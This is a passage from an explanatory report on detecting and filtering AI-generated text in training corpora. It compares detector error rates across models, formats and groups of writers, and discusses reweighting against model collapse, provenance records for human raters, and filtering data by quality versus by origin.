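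Those warnings were about truth, so the result may not carry over exactly to labels about origin. But raters could easily make a similar inference, that a page without a label is human work. If half of all pages are generated and 40% of those are labelled, a rater who assumed this would be wrong on 37.5% of the unlabelled pages.

Even a correct label of a page's origin is weak evidence about whether its claims are true. The Pravda network's false stories, for example, would still be false if a perfect record showed that people wrote them. Suppose human pages get a kind of claim right 90% of the time and generated pages 86% of the time. Before seeing any label, a rater should be 88% confident in a claim from a random page. An AI label should lower that to 86%, and the absence of one should raise it only to 88.5%. The real gap could be larger or smaller, and it surely varies by subject, but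 Dolezal and colleagues found no measurable link between generated text and false claims in their small test.

Marks may be more useful for helping a rater judge whether sources are independent. If four of the five pages that support a claim carry a chatbot's watermark, they may well be rewrites of the fifth. The watermark can't show what the chatbot copied, so the rater would still have to look for the original source.

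## Separating human from generated data after the fact

Most of the generated text already on the web has no watermark or signed record, so a developer who wants to remove it has to judge by the text itself. Detectors either measure how predictable a text is to a language model or use a classifier trained on examples of human and generated writing.

### Predictability and learned style

Language models tend to generate probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity when another model scores it. The simplest detectors flag text with perplexity below a threshold. They wrongly flag predictable human writing, such as a standard contract, and miss a chatbot's answer when a strange request leads to surprising words. Binoculars, the second detector that Visokay and colleagues used, divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under a related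 model at each point. An odd subject raises both figures, so the ratio stays low if a model wrote the text.

A classifier needs labelled examples, and these work best as matched pairs of human and generated text. If all the human examples were essays and all the generated ones were news reports, the classifier could succeed by telling essays from news. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) warns that high benchmark scores may partly reflect similar quirks in the data, since performance often drops on new subjects and on text from newer models.

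### Good results that don't always last

The best detectors make almost no mistakes in easy conditions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts and 200 generated ones, though the true error rates could be about 1.5% given samples of that size.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a harder test in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. They then trained classifiers on pairs of originals and rewrites, and set the thresholds to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

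Classifiers trained on a model's rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Those trained only on rewrites by the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Meta's Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%. These two models' vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to detect words that particular models use often.

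Classifiers also fail on models older than the ones they were trained on. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A web crawl contains text from every year since 2022, so a developer needs a detector that covers both old and new models. Running all 23 classifiers side by side caught nearly all the generated text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

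Pangram made a similar tradeoff. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The company retired that version a few weeks later, and the newer one may do better. The rewrites also kept the content of a human abstract, which probably makes them harder to detect than text a chatbot wrote from scratch.

Detection also depends on a document's format. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that the newer Pangram 4 caught only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDFs. Developers extract text from PDFs on a large scale, and technical documents are among the more valuable ones.

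### Text with more than one author

Many documents mix human and generated text. If a chatbot wrote 30% of the words in an essay, the essay counts as generated under a 20% cut-off and as human under a 50% one. *ARB* (2026) points out that benchmarks often don't state their cut-off, which makes their results incompatible.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) introduced a collection of texts that people had actually written with a model, and found that no detector was best across all datasets and definitions. Visokay and colleagues ran their two detectors on 258 of these texts, in which the model had typically written about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars flagged 34%, although the two catch fully generated English text at nearly the same rate.

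Light editing by a model can be enough for a detector to flag human writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model had polished human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are correct depends on whether the aim is to find any AI involvement or only text that a model composed.

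A detector that scores individual words, as *MixDetect* (2026) proposes, would let a developer keep a human document and note which parts a model wrote or edited. AI translations remain a gap in detection because they may express a person's ideas entirely in a model's words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 lists them as outside its scope.

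### Filtering a million documents

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 10% are synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. The filter removes 90,000 synthetic documents and 9,000 human ones. Of the 901,000 documents that remain, 10,000 are synthetic, so the synthetic share falls from 10% to about 1.1%.

Worse error rates change this result greatly. The middle rows of the table use Open Pangram's false positive rates on old web pages, which were far above the 1% that Visokay and colleagues aimed for when they set its threshold.

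| Detector's error rates | Synthetic removed | Human removed | Synthetic share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 1.1% |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 4.5% (English web pages) | 72,000 | 40,500 | 3.2% |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 28.5% (bilingual pages) | 72,000 | 256,500 | 4.2% |
| Catches 3.8%, wrongly flags 1% (an unfamiliar model) | 3,800 | 9,000 | 9.7% |

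*The same million documents under different error rates. The 72% comes from benchmark text, and the last row from scientific abstracts.*

In the last case, the filter removes more than twice as many human documents as synthetic ones and hardly changes the mixture. A developer who saw that it had discarded 12,800 documents might assume it was working. Testing the detector on fresh output from each major new model would reveal the problem.

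### Whose writing is lost

Filters wrongly remove human documents from some kinds of sites more often than others. In the pre-2022 crawls, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 7.9% of English pages on the most central sites and about 2.5% on the least central ones. It flagged 5.2% of .com pages and 2.2% of .edu pages. False flags also clustered within sites, apparently because page templates triggered them. A filter could therefore remove much of a useful site even if its average error rate were only a few percent.

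The best-known concern is that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The wrongly flagged essays had low perplexity, probably because their authors used a limited vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer of them after ChatGPT made the vocabulary more sophisticated, so a detector could penalise people for not using a chatbot.

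Newer results vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. At their standard settings, Binoculars flagged 0.0% of the unedited manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%, a classifier called RoBERTa 93.1%, and a simple test of word probabilities 100%.

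Professional editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 31.6% but lowered that of another classifier, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The author and content were the same in each pair, so the detectors were reacting to style. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native writers fare worse. Jeong works for the editing company, which has an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

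Binoculars had a near-perfect record in that study, but it was also among four public detectors that missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites in the tests by Nakajima and Mizuno. Commercial detectors may have improved on both counts. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes the May 2026 version of Pangram as having a lower false positive rate on non-native English, but gives no figure in that description.

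The effect on other groups may be smaller. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through an old detector made for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. When all posts were cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. A difference that small would barely change a training corpus, though it matters to a student accused of cheating.

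Filtering out predictable text therefore probably damages a corpus differently from model collapse. Collapse removes unusual text first, whereas these detectors tend to remove plain and formulaic human text, so the corpus may lose particular groups of writers more than rare phrasings.

### Using a detector to protect repeated training

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tested whether an imperfect detector can protect a chain of models from collapse. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text and had them write continuations of Wikipedia passages. They mixed these with human text, fine-tuned each original model again on the mixture, and repeated the process for nine generations. The training procedure had no labels showing which texts were human.

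Their detector was a classifier with 150 million parameters. It was right 94.8% of the time on material like its training data, but only 86.1% of the time on new subjects and text from GPT-4, a model it had not seen. Instead of deleting flagged texts, the researchers drew a new training set at random, giving each text the weight

weight = (1 − q)^7.5

where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a model wrote it. They derived the exponent from the detector's cut-off, to offset its habit of overestimating q. A text with q = 0.1 is about 80 times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.5. To stop a few texts from dominating, the researchers allowed no more than ten copies of each.

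In the condition that included output from earlier generations, GPT-2's perplexity rose from 29.3 to 31.8 without the detector and to 29.7 with it. SmolLM2's rose from 13.4 to 14.0 without it and to 13.6 with it. The detector prevented most of the increase in these runs, but the increase was small even without it. The detector helped most when the pool held equal amounts of human and generated text and GPT-2 sampled from all possible words, reducing GPT-2's final perplexity by 26%.

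With that equal mixture, the method outperformed training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But the method drew three texts for every human text in the pool, while the human-only comparison apparently used each human text once, so extra training may explain part of the gain.

Generated text also became easier for the detector to identify over time, because unprotected models' output grew less like human writing. Fluent text from a current chatbot might be harder to detect. Both models were small and the researchers only fine-tuned them, so it is unclear how the method would work in pretraining.

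### Scoring a whole corpus

A developer may only need to know whether a batch of documents is suspicious. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole corpus, based on how varied its vocabulary is, how quickly its rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about its predictability. They compare each measure with a sample of text from before generative models were common. If the three measures varied independently, the score would be

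score = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

where each z is the distance from the clean average in standard deviations. Distances of 2, 1 and 2 would give a score of 3. The full formula also allows for measures that tend to move together, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice.

The tests so far are tiny. In 36 artificial corpora of 20 documents each, the score's rank correlation with the contaminated share was 0.93, but vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97. This contamination consisted of repetitive hand-written templates, which a vocabulary test can easily detect. With text from small language models, a generated document scored higher than a clean one 82% to 96% of the time, even when none of the three scoring models came from the generator's family.

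When the researchers calibrated a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean documents on the same 15 documents that had defined "clean", it flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. When they used a separate set of 100 documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for every kind of text. Most of these documents came from templates, so the rates could differ for real contracts.

In one test, removing the suspicious parts of a corpus brought no benefit. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a corpus that was 70% contaminated, removed the pieces with the highest suspicion scores in stages, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. With anywhere from none to 60% of the corpus removed, the model recalled all eight facts, or seven in a second version. With 75% removed, it recalled only six, or five in the second version, because the filter had begun to delete the facts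 themselves. Contamination had done no measurable harm in this test for the filter to undo.

The researchers haven't yet tested the score on repeatedly trained models or compared it with existing detectors. Computing time is another obstacle. On one processor core, without the usual optimisations, scoring a billion tokens took an estimated 3,700 to 7,000 hours. At that rate, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need 22 to 42 million hours. Graphics processors would greatly reduce the time, and a quick first pass cut it by 62% in the researchers' test.

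### Old archives and licensed text

A reliable date can settle whether text came from a chatbot when its style can't. The 30 Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021 contain very roughly 48 billion captures with enough text to analyse, based on the average snapshot size that Visokay and colleagues report. Many captures repeat the same page, but almost none of the text came from a chatbot. The date has to be the capture date, because a site can put any date on a new article.

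This stock can't grow, and it becomes more outdated every year. A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would have no information about the news and new software of the past four years, and the ordinary speech it learned would become dated too. A developer can still use the old text as reference data in each round of training and take newer facts from newer sources. But as the archive ages, it will differ from newer sources more often for legitimate reasons, so a developer shouldn't treat every difference as an error.

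Licensed sources can supply newer writing. Newspapers and scientific publishers know who their authors are, and a contract can require them to disclose how those authors used AI. But a licence doesn't establish that people wrote the text. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of American newspaper articles from summer 2025, mostly in small local papers. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models had modified at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Licensed text also costs money and covers fewer subjects and kinds of people than the open web.

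The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, traces the sources, creators and licences of datasets that pass from one developer to another. It has found that the pages where people download datasets often omit or misstate the licence. Its records can show that a dataset's makers openly generated it with a particular model, but not that an annotator secretly pasted in a chatbot's answer, because the makers didn't know about it.

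### What a record of a rating should contain

A useful record of a preference judgement would begin before the rater makes it. It would include a lasting pseudonym for the rater, their relevant expertise and languages, the models that wrote the two answers, and the version of the instructions used. It would also list the search engines and chatbots the rater used, and any suggestions shown on the screen. Finally, it would include the date, the time spent, and copies of the pages consulted, since pages may change.

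With this information, a developer who learned that a web page was false could find every judgement that relied on it. If raters' choices shifted after a chatbot update, the developer could check whether the shift appeared only among those who used that chatbot. The developer could do neither with a file that contains only two answers and the rater's choice.

The record's accuracy would depend on the raters' honesty, which is a reason to allow chatbots under rules like Skywork's instead of banning them. The developer could also have a sample of raters work under supervision and compare their choices with everyone else's.

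The larger drawback is the loss of privacy. A rater's search log, or hundreds of their judgements on sensitive questions, may reveal their health or politics. A pseudonym offers little protection in a team of 40, where a language and a specialism may be enough to identify someone. A developer could limit recording to a dedicated browser, store the key to the pseudonyms separately, delete detailed logs after a fixed period, and publish only summaries. However, each step makes it harder for outsiders to check the data.

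If a judgement takes three minutes and costs a dollar, spending another 30 seconds noting the sources adds about 17 cents. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, which has some 160,000 comparisons, that comes to about $27,000, excluding software, secure storage and staff to examine the records. This is small next to the cost of training a large model, though a university group might have to collect fewer judgements.

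### Origin or quality

All these methods try to establish where data came from, but a developer might reasonably ask whether to select it by quality instead. The case for this is that people write plenty of spam and false claims, while generated text can be useful. Rephrased web pages sped up pretraining in the Meta team's experiments, and models trained on selected generated summaries could outperform the model that wrote them. Developers can also judge the quality of a human essay that a chatbot has polished, even though it can't simply be labelled human or generated. Selecting by quality also avoids discarding good writers' work because their style resembles a machine's.

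The case for selecting by origin is that a quality check usually looks at one document at a time and can find only the faults that the checker recognises. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 accurate, well-written pages on a subject, and 900 of them are chatbot rewrites of the same article. A quality filter would keep them all, and software that removes duplicates may miss the rewrites because their wording differs. Excluding generated text would leave 100 pages by people who may have noticed different things. Reference data also needs to come from outside the training loop, because text that looks good may have the same bias as the model it is supposed to correct.

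There is a stronger case for filtering most pretraining text by quality than by origin, because detectors make too many mistakes on web text and remove some text that would have helped. Origin still matters for keeping a protected stock of human text and for measuring how much of the rest is repetitive. It also matters for preference data whenever raters are supposed to represent the public, because a chatbot's choice between two answers isn't evidence of what people prefer, even if it is better reasoned than a tired rater's.
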